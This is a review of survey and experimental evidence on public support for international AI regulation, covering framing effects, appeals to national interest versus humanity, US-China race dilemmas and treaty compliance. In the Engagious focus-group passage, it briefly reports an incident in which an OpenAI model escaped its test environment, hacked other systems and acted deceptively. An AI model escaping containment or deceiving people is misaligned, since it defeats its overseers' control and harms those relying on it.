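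For AI, the evidence on cost is thinner. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, by Gallego and Kuo, describes a separate experiment in the same six countries, in which respondents read about AI's risks, the costs of regulation, or alternatives to government rules. Across most areas of AI policy, mentioning the costs lowered support for regulation more than any other argument. Polls that leave out costs probably overstate how many people would support an actual AI treaty. It is hard to predict how far support would fall, because slowing AI down would not produce a monthly bill. It would delay products or lower share prices, which many voters might never notice unless opponents of the treaty pointed it out.

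### How a body works and what it achieves

Researchers on legitimacy distinguish between trusting an international organization for its procedure (how it makes decisions) and for its performance (what those decisions achieve). A voter who cares mainly about performance might accept a secretive AI agency that prevented disasters, while one who cares about procedure would want to know who sat on its board.

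The design and wording of a proposal both affect support. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Respondents read one sentence praising an organization, which began "As you may have heard", and then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's handling of military conflicts, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

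The table shows how much each sentence raised confidence, averaged over the three rounds. The wording is abbreviated from the round on military conflicts. "Technocratic" refers to efficiency and expertise.

| Quality | Procedure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | It meets in public: +0.43 | It strengthens democracy in affected countries: +0.53 |
| Technocratic | It responds on time: +0.46 | Its actions are effective: +0.37 |
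| Fair | All countries have an equal say: +0.26 | It benefits everyone equally: +0.38 |

All six effects are statistically significant. The largest is about as big as the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group. Each effect has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the order of those in the middle is uncertain. The sentence saying that every country has an equal say had the smallest effect, perhaps because some respondents knew it was untrue. Five countries can veto Security Council decisions, and votes in the IMF depend on how much each member pays in.

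The effects differed between the three rounds. Five of the six sentences significantly raised confidence in the IMF, but only the two about democracy did so for the UN's role in conflicts, and none did for its work on climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of the IMF because it has more authority than the UN's climate body. They also note that people know less about the IMF, so a new fact can change their view of it more easily, whereas the 2015 Paris climate agreement may have left them with firmer opinions about the UN and climate. An international AI agency would be unfamiliar at first, so if familiarity explains the difference, information about how it worked could influence opinion more in its early years than later.

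### Do people just like the word "democratic"?

Few people will say they oppose free elections, fairness or effectiveness. A sceptic could argue that the rise in support for a world government from 48% to 67% reflects how much people like the word "democratic" rather than what they think of the institution. The word is popular almost everywhere, and even some dictatorships use it in their official names.

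The best reply is that, in the same experiment, the version limited to global issues reached 66% support without using the word. This does not settle the matter alone, because respondents may have liked "international peace" just as much. The climate treaty results are harder to explain in this way, because several of the treaties' features were plain numbers. Support changed substantially depending on whether a treaty had 20 or 80 countries, and those numbers are unlikely to have emotional appeal in themselves.

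Dellmuth and colleagues also defend their result by arguing that if any kind words raised confidence, their six sentences would have worked equally well for every organization, and they did not. This argument is weaker than it seems, because all six estimates for climate were positive and, with margins of error of about 0.3 points, some real effects could have gone undetected. A prompt response raised confidence by nearly the same amount for climate (0.29) and conflicts (0.32). But public meetings raised confidence in the IMF by 0.53 and in the UN's climate work by only 0.07, a gap that a general liking for kind words would not easily produce.

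The design of an institution affects support, apart from any praise in its description. Favourable wording casts more doubt on the level of support than on how much support changes with the design. The survey on world government described elections but not their consequences. It did not tell British respondents that their country might hold less than 1% of the seats in a world parliament, or that a foreign majority could outvote it on climate policy. The 69% who said yes to the combined version had read a description of only its attractions. To better estimate how people would vote, researchers could state the voting rules without adjectives and include a decision that the respondent's own country would lose.

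### When a different alternative changes the answer

Support in ordinary polls also depends on how the question is asked. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways. The institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), puts support at between 59% and 78%. The institute is an American nonprofit "advocating for a more measured approach to AI development", according to Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*.

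At least part of that 19-point gap arose because the questions offered different things. The 78% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation of AI systems, which only 8% wanted. The 59% supported an existing arrangement in which government experts test models for national security risks, after reading critics' warning that it could give the government too much influence over private companies. Two other questions were more alike, since both concerned a formal safety review before an advanced model's release. In one, 65% supported the review after reading arguments for and against it. In the other, which compared the review to the approval of new drugs, 68% preferred it to letting companies test their own models. Changing the wording of roughly the same policy therefore moved support by only three points.

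Changing the alternative had a much larger effect. The AI Policy Institute proposed a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the other choice was mandatory safety standards, 21% did, although the description of the ban was almost identical. Support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% once voters could choose data centres with safety rules instead. The institute interprets support for the AI ban as opposition to having no rules more than a desire for prohibition. If that is right, opponents of an international ban could draw support away from it by offering strict national standards instead.

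The same survey asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Respondents also read that such agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% against, which was less support than any of the eight versions of federal oversight received. The parties were fairly close, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour.

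A month earlier, the parties had looked much further apart. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters that offered a choice between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while about the same share of Republicans chose independence. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a fair number of Republicans will approve of shared standards when asked about them alone, but will choose American independence if a question or a rival politician offers it.

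## Appeals to national interest and appeals to humanity

Someone who wants Republicans to choose shared AI standards over American independence can argue that cooperation would make the United States safer or richer, or that Americans owe something to people everywhere, who could all be harmed by a badly governed technology. Campaigners often use both appeals in the same speech, but the two rest on different ideas of what sceptics object to, and those ideas imply different reactions.

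### The case for each appeal

Most sceptics of international authority put their own country first. An appeal to national interest can persuade them without changing that priority, because it disputes only the factual belief that their country does better by itself. An American who wants the United States to lead in AI might support common safety standards if she came to believe that an accident in a Chinese laboratory could shut down American hospitals. This appeal should therefore work at least as well on sceptics as on anyone else. Many internationalists already favour cooperation, so their support has less room to grow.

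Appeals to national interest have a weakness, because a country often gains most when others restrain themselves and it does not. If every other government slowed down its AI companies, the one that carried on would have both a safer world and a technological lead. National interest supports joining an agreement only if joining brings others in, and a sceptic may doubt that a rival would comply. Opponents of an agreement usually appeal to national interest too.

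An appeal to humanity gives people a reason to contribute even when their country could leave the work to others. It may also remain persuasive for longer, because voters who support a treaty out of duty rather than for its economic benefits still have a reason to keep it in a year when it costs more than it brings in. But the appeal relies on a premise many sceptics reject, that harm to foreigners should weigh heavily in their own government's decisions. It should therefore work best on people who are already internationalists, and it could annoy committed nationalists.

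### Three messages about an AI arms race

The most direct test on AI dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults. They published the results in January 2019, in a report whose chapter on China is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every respondent first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups also read one of the following messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

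- **Nationalist:** The United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.
- **Arms-race risk:** Both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, with catastrophic accidents. The entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
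- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents came first. The physicist Stephen Hawking then warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but added that researchers "can create AI for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some American advantages. Cooperation here meant joint research or common safety standards, which is much less than a treaty with inspectors.

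| Message | Invest in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| Arms-race risk | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the risk message had a clear effect, and only on military investment. GovAI reports that it decreased agreement by 27%, but the share who agreed fell by just three percentage points. The 27% matches the relative fall in the average score. GovAI's *Appendix A* explains that the researchers counted each "don't know" as the average answer, and on that basis the score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. This percentage depends on where the scale begins. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the score would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%.

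The risk message mostly weakened enthusiasm for military investment and created some opposition to it. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, while disagreement rose by six points. Support for cooperation with China rose by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that respondents did not treat the two policies as alternatives. Their answers on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, and GovAI's *Appendix C* gives only −0.12 among those who had read the risk message. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing messages that explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely.

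The nationalist message did not raise support for military investment either. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the message added little to what all participants had already read. Many Americans also already thought well of Chinese AI. Elsewhere in the survey, 45% rated Chinese AI research above average for an industrialised country, while 36% said the same of American research.

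The design cannot support the conclusion that fear works and idealism doesn't. The risk and humanity messages opened with the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, so the difference between their results must come from the quotations or from chance. People may have reacted to Musk, to the words "World War Three" or to Hawking's hopeful ending. Chance is a serious possibility because testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one looked significant.

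No group read a direct argument that cooperation would serve the United States. The nationalist message was an argument for competing. The risk message came closest, since Americans would suffer in a world war like everyone else. The humanity message included no claim that Americans had duties to other peoples.

The experiment is dated. Respondents took part about four years before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the same messages. In RAND's 2025 survey, 72% of American respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were no more or less concerned than others, which RAND takes as a sign that the worry is about China in general. If so, a warning about AI accidents might not change it. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk in AI were more accepting of its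 military use, which is another reason not to assume that a frightened public will want fewer AI weapons.

### Five reasons to share vaccines

Gautam Nair and Kyle Peyton ran a fairer comparison, because all their messages argued for the same policy. Their article, *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, includes an experiment from September and October 2021 with 4,214 American adults. Five groups each read a message that described a problem caused by the pandemic and proposed that the United States coordinate the response. A sixth group read no message.

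The researchers combined three measures of support into one index. Respondents said how much of the $50 billion cost of vaccinating the world their government should pay, and whether they would sign a petition asking Congress to spend more. They also decided how much of a $10 bonus to give to COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme. In the group that read nothing, the median respondent wanted the United States to pay about 30% of the cost and gave $5 to COVAX, and 38% were willing to sign the petition.

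The table shows how far each message raised the index, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| Economic benefits: vaccination would cost little and bring large gains in growth and trade | 0.16 |
| Mutation risk: global vaccination would help prevent new variants | 0.12 |
| Global inequality: poor countries had received under 1% of doses | 0.11 |
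| Vaccine diplomacy: China and Russia were using vaccines to gain influence | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Past success: the United States had led efforts against diseases such as AIDS | 0.08 (not significant) |

All of these effects are small. The best message moved people by about a sixth of the distance between Republicans and Democrats in the control group, who were about one standard deviation apart. Only about 17% of those who said they would sign the petition followed the link to send it.

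Nair and Peyton conclude that stressing low costs and economic benefits is the most promising approach. That message ranked first, but it led the inequality message by only 0.05, and each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.08. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-interest persuades better than concern for the poor. The economic message also told people that vaccination was cheap, and since Americans dislike costly agreements, that fact may explain much of the message's effect. The message about rivalry with China and Russia, also an appeal to national interest, did no better than the appeal to fairness.

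The researchers' April 2021 survey helps explain why both kinds of argument had some effect. Two-thirds of respondents wanted enough vaccines for Americans even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. But they also took foreigners' needs seriously when choosing between individuals. In pairs of one American and one foreigner, they picked Americans at low risk of serious illness 52% of the time and foreigners at high risk 49% of the time, so being American helped a candidate about as much as being at high rather than low risk.

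National interest mattered more when it was part of the agreement itself. Nair and Peyton estimate that a five-year, $50 billion plan to help the countries most at risk, with the United States paying half, would win 49% of comparisons if the money bought foreign vaccines, 60% if it bought American-made ones, and 62% if it bought vaccine patents. But respondents preferred agreements that favoured the countries most at risk, which they chose 53% of the time, to those that favoured American allies, which they chose 47% of the time. They seem to have been more comfortable with aid that benefited American factories than with aid as a tool of foreign policy.

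### Joining the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It could put a country's own soldiers on trial, which many citizens object to more strongly than the cost of sharing vaccines. The United States helped draft the court's founding treaty but never joined.

In July 2018 the political scientist Kelebogile Zvobgo surveyed 1,020 American adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group read a human rights argument for joining the court, another read a national interest argument against it, a third read both, and a fourth read neither. Zvobgo gives the shares who then agreed that the United States should join in Good Authority's *The Trump administration opposes the International Criminal Court. Do Americans agree?* (2019):

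| Argument read | Wanted to join |
|---|---|
| Neither | 56% |
| Human rights, for joining | 65% |
| National interest, against joining | 42% |
| Both | 48% |

Reading the opposing argument lowered support by 14 points, and reading the supporting argument raised it by nine. Support among people who read both was eight points lower than among those who read neither. If the groups were of equal size, each difference has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the fall is clear, the rise is borderline, and the eight-point gap could be due to chance. The full article, *Human Rights versus National Interests* (Zvobgo 2019), uses more detailed answers and finds that people who read both arguments did differ appreciably from the control group, though their views were more moderate than those of people who read only one.

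This result shows that national interest is a powerful argument against an institution that could punish one's own citizens, and that a moral argument may not fully make up for the damage. It does not show that supporters of the court should appeal to national interest, because only opponents did so in the experiment. When Zvobgo asked people for their reasons, most of those who had read the human rights argument and wanted to join mentioned the influence the United States could have on the court and on human rights worldwide.

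Zvobgo found that beliefs about whether international organizations are effective and impartial mattered at least as much as the arguments. Those beliefs were not randomly assigned, so they may reflect a general liking for such bodies. But the finding is consistent with the reasons people gave. Among those who read the national interest argument and opposed joining, the most common worry was that the court might be biased against the United States. Evidence of fair treatment would probably do more to address that worry than a reminder of the victims.

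The threat to Americans was still hypothetical for most of these respondents, half of whom had known nothing about the International Criminal Court. In 2020 the court's chief prosecutor opened an investigation into alleged American crimes in Afghanistan. Zvobgo (2021), in *Do Americans Support War Crimes Prosecutions*, points out that earlier findings of public support came before that investigation, so it was an open question whether Americans supported the court only as long as it didn't investigate them. *Home-State Interest, Nationalism, and the Legitimacy of the International Criminal Court* (2021) reports a British experiment which suggests that such conditional support is common. People's view of whether the court served their country's interests strongly affected how legitimate they found it, and the size of the effect depended on how nationalist they were.

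### Do the experiments agree?

The results appear to conflict. An appeal to humanity had no measurable effect on support for cooperation on AI, increased support a little for vaccines, and increased it more for the court. Some of the conflict disappears after accounting for which side each message took and what sacrifices cooperation would have required.

| Experiment | What the United States would give up | Appeal to national interest | Appeal to humanity |
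|---|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Some advantages over China | Against cooperating: no clear effect | For cooperating: no clear effect |
| Vaccines | Money | For sharing: +0.16 standard deviations | For sharing: +0.11 standard deviations |
| Criminal court | Americans' protection from prosecution | Against joining: −14 points | For joining: +9 points |

For vaccines, self-interest and duty supported the same policy, and each persuaded a few people. For the court, they conflicted, and self-interest had the larger effect. An AI agreement between rivals would probably be more like the court, since opponents could say that it weakened the country's defences. Supporters would then need their own argument from national interest, and none of these experiments tested one for an AI agreement.

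Familiarity may matter here too, as it may have with the IMF and the UN's climate work. The arguments about the court had larger effects than any of the vaccine messages, perhaps because many respondents had no existing opinion of the court, whereas most Americans had been hearing about vaccines for a year by late 2021.

Li, who studied distrust between Americans and Chinese over AI, suggests a message that avoids the choice between interest and duty. People who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation trusted a wider range of actors, including rivals. Li infers that stressing shared benefits might narrow the gap in trust. But trusting people may simply think well of both AI and foreigners, in which case hearing about shared benefits would not make others more trusting.

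The evidence is thinnest on which audiences these appeals persuade. The main results on the arms race and the criminal court are averages across all participants, and an average can rise even if sceptics don't change their views. Only the vaccine study measured nationalism and party loyalty before people read the messages and then looked for differences in how the messages affected them. It used an algorithm that searches for groups with unusual reactions, and found no compelling evidence of any.

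That result does not match either strategy's initial prediction. Nationalists did not respond noticeably better to the economic argument or noticeably worse to the inequality argument. But with only about 700 people per message and such small effects, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. The safest reading is that no message had a large effect on sceptics, good or bad.

### Patriotism as a moral appeal

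Some researchers think arguments fail with sceptics because they rest on the speaker's morals instead of the listener's. They propose moral reframing, which means defending a position with values the audience already holds. A patriotic appeal of this kind differs from an appeal to national interest because it presents a policy as an act of loyalty to the country, whether or not the country benefits.

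In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele, who has studied framing for almost three decades, recommends building messages around the audience's values. He gives the example of American conservatives who talk about "energy independence" instead of climate change. His recommendation is expert advice rather than an experimental result.

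The best-known experiments also concern the environment. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had Americans read about pollution as a threat to purity, a value that matters more to conservatives. The message largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. In *Red, White, and Blue Enough to Be Green* (2016), Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden presented protecting nature as a matter of patriotism, respect for authority and purity, and conservatives became considerably more favourable to it. Because the message combined three values, patriotism may not have caused the change.

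Evidence is weaker for a related idea, that conservatives care more about the environment when a message compares the present with a better past. Baldwin and Lammers reported this effect in 2016, but Stanley and colleagues did not reproduce it when they repeated the work in 2021. The failed replication concerns nostalgia rather than patriotism, but it is a reason not to rely on a few striking results about which messages appeal to conservatives.

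The environmental experiments have one advantage over those on AI and the criminal court in that they report results for conservatives separately. But a conservative who doubts the case for environmental rules need not be sceptical of international authority, since a country can clean up its rivers without an international agreement. Scheufele says that appeals to energy independence and to climate change lead to identical policies. This may be true of building wind turbines, but it is much less true of a climate treaty, because a voter who wants her country to depend on nobody has no obvious reason to accept foreign inspectors. Similarly, a patriotic case for AI safety could win support for strict national rules without reducing opposition to a treaty, and could even increase that opposition.

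A patriotic message would have to make leading or joining an international agreement a source of national pride in order to help it. The nearest thing to a test is the vaccine message about America's past success in leading the fight against AIDS. Nair and Peyton wrote it to answer doubts about whether aid works, not to stir patriotism, but it presented international leadership as an American achievement. It had the smallest estimated effect of the five messages.

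## The objection that a rival will not comply

An American who fears an AI disaster can still oppose a treaty because she expects China to sign it and secretly break it. This objection is more concrete than a general dislike of international authority because it concerns what another government will do, so evidence could in principle answer it.

### The same race seen in two ways

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. The table shows how two Americans, Paul and Carol, rate each outcome for the United States, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Paul thinks the winner of the race will gain lasting power over the loser. Carol thinks a country racing to build powerful AI may lose control of the AI, even if the country wins. The ratings for China are the same, with the two countries' roles reversed.

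| United States | China | Value to Paul | Value to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Restrains | Races | 1 | 1 |

For Paul, racing is better whatever China does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. A Chinese official who thinks like Paul will race too, so both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

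Carol most wants both countries to hold back, and she thinks neither would gain by cheating. She may still want to race if she doubts that China sees things as she does. If *p* is the chance that China restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to her on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. This is known as an assurance game because each side needs assurance about the other more than it needs to change its own preferences.

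To give Paul the same preferences as Carol, a message has to convince him that winning the race is dangerous for the winner. Carol needs a reason to expect that China will comply or that being cheated would do limited harm. If inspectors could catch a violation early, for example, the value of the worst outcome might rise from 1 to 1.5, and Carol would then accept restraint if she thought the chance of Chinese compliance was above one in three. Paul would still prefer to race unless breaking an agreement became less rewarding, perhaps because other countries would punish it.

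The 2018 message about catastrophic accidents in an arms race was aimed at people like Paul and included no reason to trust China. This may be why it weakened support for military investment without raising support for cooperation.

### What Americans answer when China is in the question

Large majorities of Americans put safety ahead of speed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, reports that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% would not. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% favoured slowing down. However, the question about standards did not ask whether people would still support them if China took the lead.

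Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone who mainly fears what people will do with AI has a reason to want the most powerful systems in American hands.

Many people who want AI kept under human control also care about competing with China. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them. President Trump presents the two goals as a choice, and opposes a slowdown because he says it would give China an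 advantage.

Republicans and Democrats differ more on whether the United States should lead in AI than on AI safety. In a June survey of 3,488 adults for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over holding this view compared with 26% of those under 30.

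Pew also asked which country was ahead. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said neither and 33% were unsure. The usual objection to a treaty is that restraint would throw away an American lead, but three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think the United States is. People who think China is ahead could see a mutual freeze as a way to halt its progress, or as a way to keep the United States in second place permanently. No published poll seems to have asked them which view they hold.

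Other pollsters have made respondents choose between safety and the race:

- In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China".
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April a majority wanted stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.
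- Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) puts the share of voters who ranked safe use above competition with China at two-thirds.
- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

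The word "careful" probably attracted support in the Fox survey, since few people oppose being careful. It cannot explain why the Change Research and Politico results differ. Both polls mentioned that the lead could be lost, but Change Research offered "stricter rules", which many voters want for reasons unrelated to China, whereas Politico asked about slowing down.

Pollsters have been testing this trade-off for three years. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans that put the argument "better us than China" in five ways. Vox reports that a majority rejected it each time. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even if American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. However, America's New Majority Project, which publishes polling with advice on how to use it, found that a plurality considered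 Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions, though only a minority in its polling favoured rapid development.

Nearly all these questions treat China's behaviour as fixed. In effect, they ask whether the United States should hold back while China races. That is the worst outcome for both Paul and Carol. So many people still say yes that there seems to be a third type of voter, who thinks racing is so harmful that her country should refrain whatever China does. People may also not picture the consequences of falling behind when they answer.

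In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, covered in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, the AI Policy Institute asked a question closer to mutual restraint. Half wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% wanted to build it as fast as possible to outpace China. But the first option still involved the United States imposing restraint on others from a position of strength, which is more comfortable than agreeing to it as an equal.

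### Distrust on both sides

Chinese citizens have the same worry about the United States. In Li's parallel surveys, Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and their rival least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. So neither public gives much weight to promises from the other's government.

Li's list suggests that Americans should find a European or scientific inspector's report that China had kept to the rules more believable than China's own statement, but less believable than a report from their own government. A treaty might therefore do best to let each country send its own inspectors alongside neutral ones. This is an inference, because Li asked about trust in general and not about reports of compliance.

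Distrust of China could lead people to want an agreement with strict, checkable terms, but it could equally lead them to reject any agreement. In the seven-country conjoint experiment, Americans were on average indifferent between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, but the proposals did not mention what the rival would do.

### Conservative men who wanted China bound

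Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the best evidence that distrust can lead to support for a treaty. Engagious, an American research firm, held focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment as they listen to a script. Engagious does not name a client or give the number of participants.

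Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get hold of AI chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

These men saw the fear that China would not comply as a reason for a treaty. They objected to one-sided restraint, which a treaty is meant to replace. A campaigner who hears "what about China?" may therefore be talking to someone closer to agreeing than he sounds. But Engagious reports this of "most" of "some" men in a few focus groups, which could be a handful of people, and does not describe the agreement they supported. It is also easier to support binding China than to accept Chinese inspectors in Texas.

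The same tests suggest how someone like Paul might come to think like Carol. In July the script used warnings from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. By August the full story of the Hugging Face incident was public: an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. The firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, and reports a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

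An AI that escapes from an American company makes the danger of winning easier to imagine. However, the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it also changed other passages. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with an argument that AI is dehumanizing. It therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from the incident.

Conservatives remained reluctant about regulation in general but responded better to specific measures. In the script, these included a switch to turn off AI in a crisis and stronger export controls on chips. Describing a treaty by what it would make China do may likewise appeal to them more than calling it "global governance".

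### How citizens react when other countries cheat

If people were conditional cooperators, they would support restraint more when other countries restrained themselves and less when they did not. Researchers have examined this most closely for climate policy, where each country also benefits from others' efforts and can be tempted to leave the work to them.

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, drew on surveys in 26 countries and found that most people's views depended less on what others did than the theory of conditional cooperation assumes. In one survey, covering the United States and 12 European countries, 79% of respondents wanted to do as much as possible to fight climate change even if others did less, and 21% wanted to do only as much as others. In the United States, the figures were 76% and 24%.

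They then asked 708 Americans, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, how the United States should change its use of fossil fuels in five situations, from a large increase in other countries' use to a large decrease. The researchers scored the answers from −100 (the United States should burn a lot more) to 100 (a lot less). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady, 64 when they cut it a little and above 70 when they cut it a lot. The average did not fall when other countries burned more.

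Tingley and Tomz also looked at each person's five answers. They found that 55% gave the same answer every time, 23% consistently followed other countries, up or down, and 5% consistently did the opposite, either making up for others' pollution or taking advantage of their restraint. Following was somewhat more common among Republicans (28%) than Democrats (21%), although chance could explain the difference. These figures are no evidence that Republicans ignore what other countries do.

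People were unwilling to copy countries that cheated, but they did not excuse them either. The respondents read about a country that had said it would cut its fossil fuel use but then greatly increased it. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the country had promised the cut in a treaty.

| The United States should | Country gave its word | Country signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
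| Criticize the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Take no action | 19% | 11% |

The treaty included no penalties of its own, but it raised support for cutting off trade with a violator by 14 points and for publicly criticising one by 11. The sample leaned heavily towards Democrats, and respondents were not told what a trade ban would cost them.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this objection in the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Before respondents chose between climate agreements, some saw how their own country's coal use compared with that of other countries. Learning that others were burning more coal reduced support for the most popular agreement only modestly, if at all. In one case, when the information was about Britain, the probability of accepting the agreement fell by 12 percentage points but stayed above 75%.

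Chinese respondents barely reacted. Americans who learned that China's coal use had risen became more supportive of including China and of agreements with a formal legal basis. The conservative men in the Engagious groups reacted similarly. Some people respond to a rival's bad behaviour by wanting to bind it to an agreement rather than give up on one.

The experiment offers limited reassurance for two reasons. Respondents had to choose between agreements, so those who wanted no agreement could not say so. A majority of the Chinese respondents also misread the chart of China's coal use, although excluding those who did left the results unchanged. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suspect the misreading may reflect the political climate in China.

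### How much it helps when others join

Other researchers dispute that foreign behaviour hardly matters. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom whether they approved of a carbon tax, a tax on the carbon content of fuels. Approval was 53% if their own country would introduce the tax alone and 59% if other major economies would introduce it too.

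These results conflict less than they appear to. In both studies, many people favoured action whatever others did, and a minority came round when others took part. Of every hundred people, 47 would not have approved of a tax by their country alone, and six more people supported the tax if other countries introduced one too. If the involvement of other countries put nobody off, it won over about one in eight of those 47. Those people may be decisive for a campaign that needs a majority. That would leave about seven in eight who had other objections or did not believe that the other countries would introduce the tax.

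The researchers also varied what respondents read about how effective the tax would be. When experts expected it to avoid most of the damage from climate change, approval rose from 57% for a country acting alone to 62% for several acting together. When experts expected it to avoid only a little of the damage, adding other countries made almost no difference. People seem to have welcomed foreign participation only when the policy was expected to be effective, though the difference between these conditions is not quite statistically significant. Fairness also played a part, since people who read about joint action were more likely to expect the costs to be divided fairly.

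Bechtel and colleagues' second study was a conjoint experiment in which respondents, this time including Americans, chose between scenarios that set costs for their own country and for other major economies. Respondents disliked higher costs abroad about a third as much as they disliked higher costs at home. Simple self-interest would not predict this, because someone who wanted others to carry the burden would have preferred higher costs abroad. Perhaps respondents sympathized with foreign households, or expected that their own country would have to match the foreign effort.

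### Inspections, penalties and exit clauses

Inspections answer the objection most directly because they let countries check whether a rival is complying instead of trusting it. In the earlier climate experiments, people preferred an independent monitor to governments that check themselves. For AI, the argument should probably stress what inspectors could detect, such as a secret data centre, and how quickly, more than how many countries have signed, since foreign participation in an ineffective policy persuaded hardly anyone.

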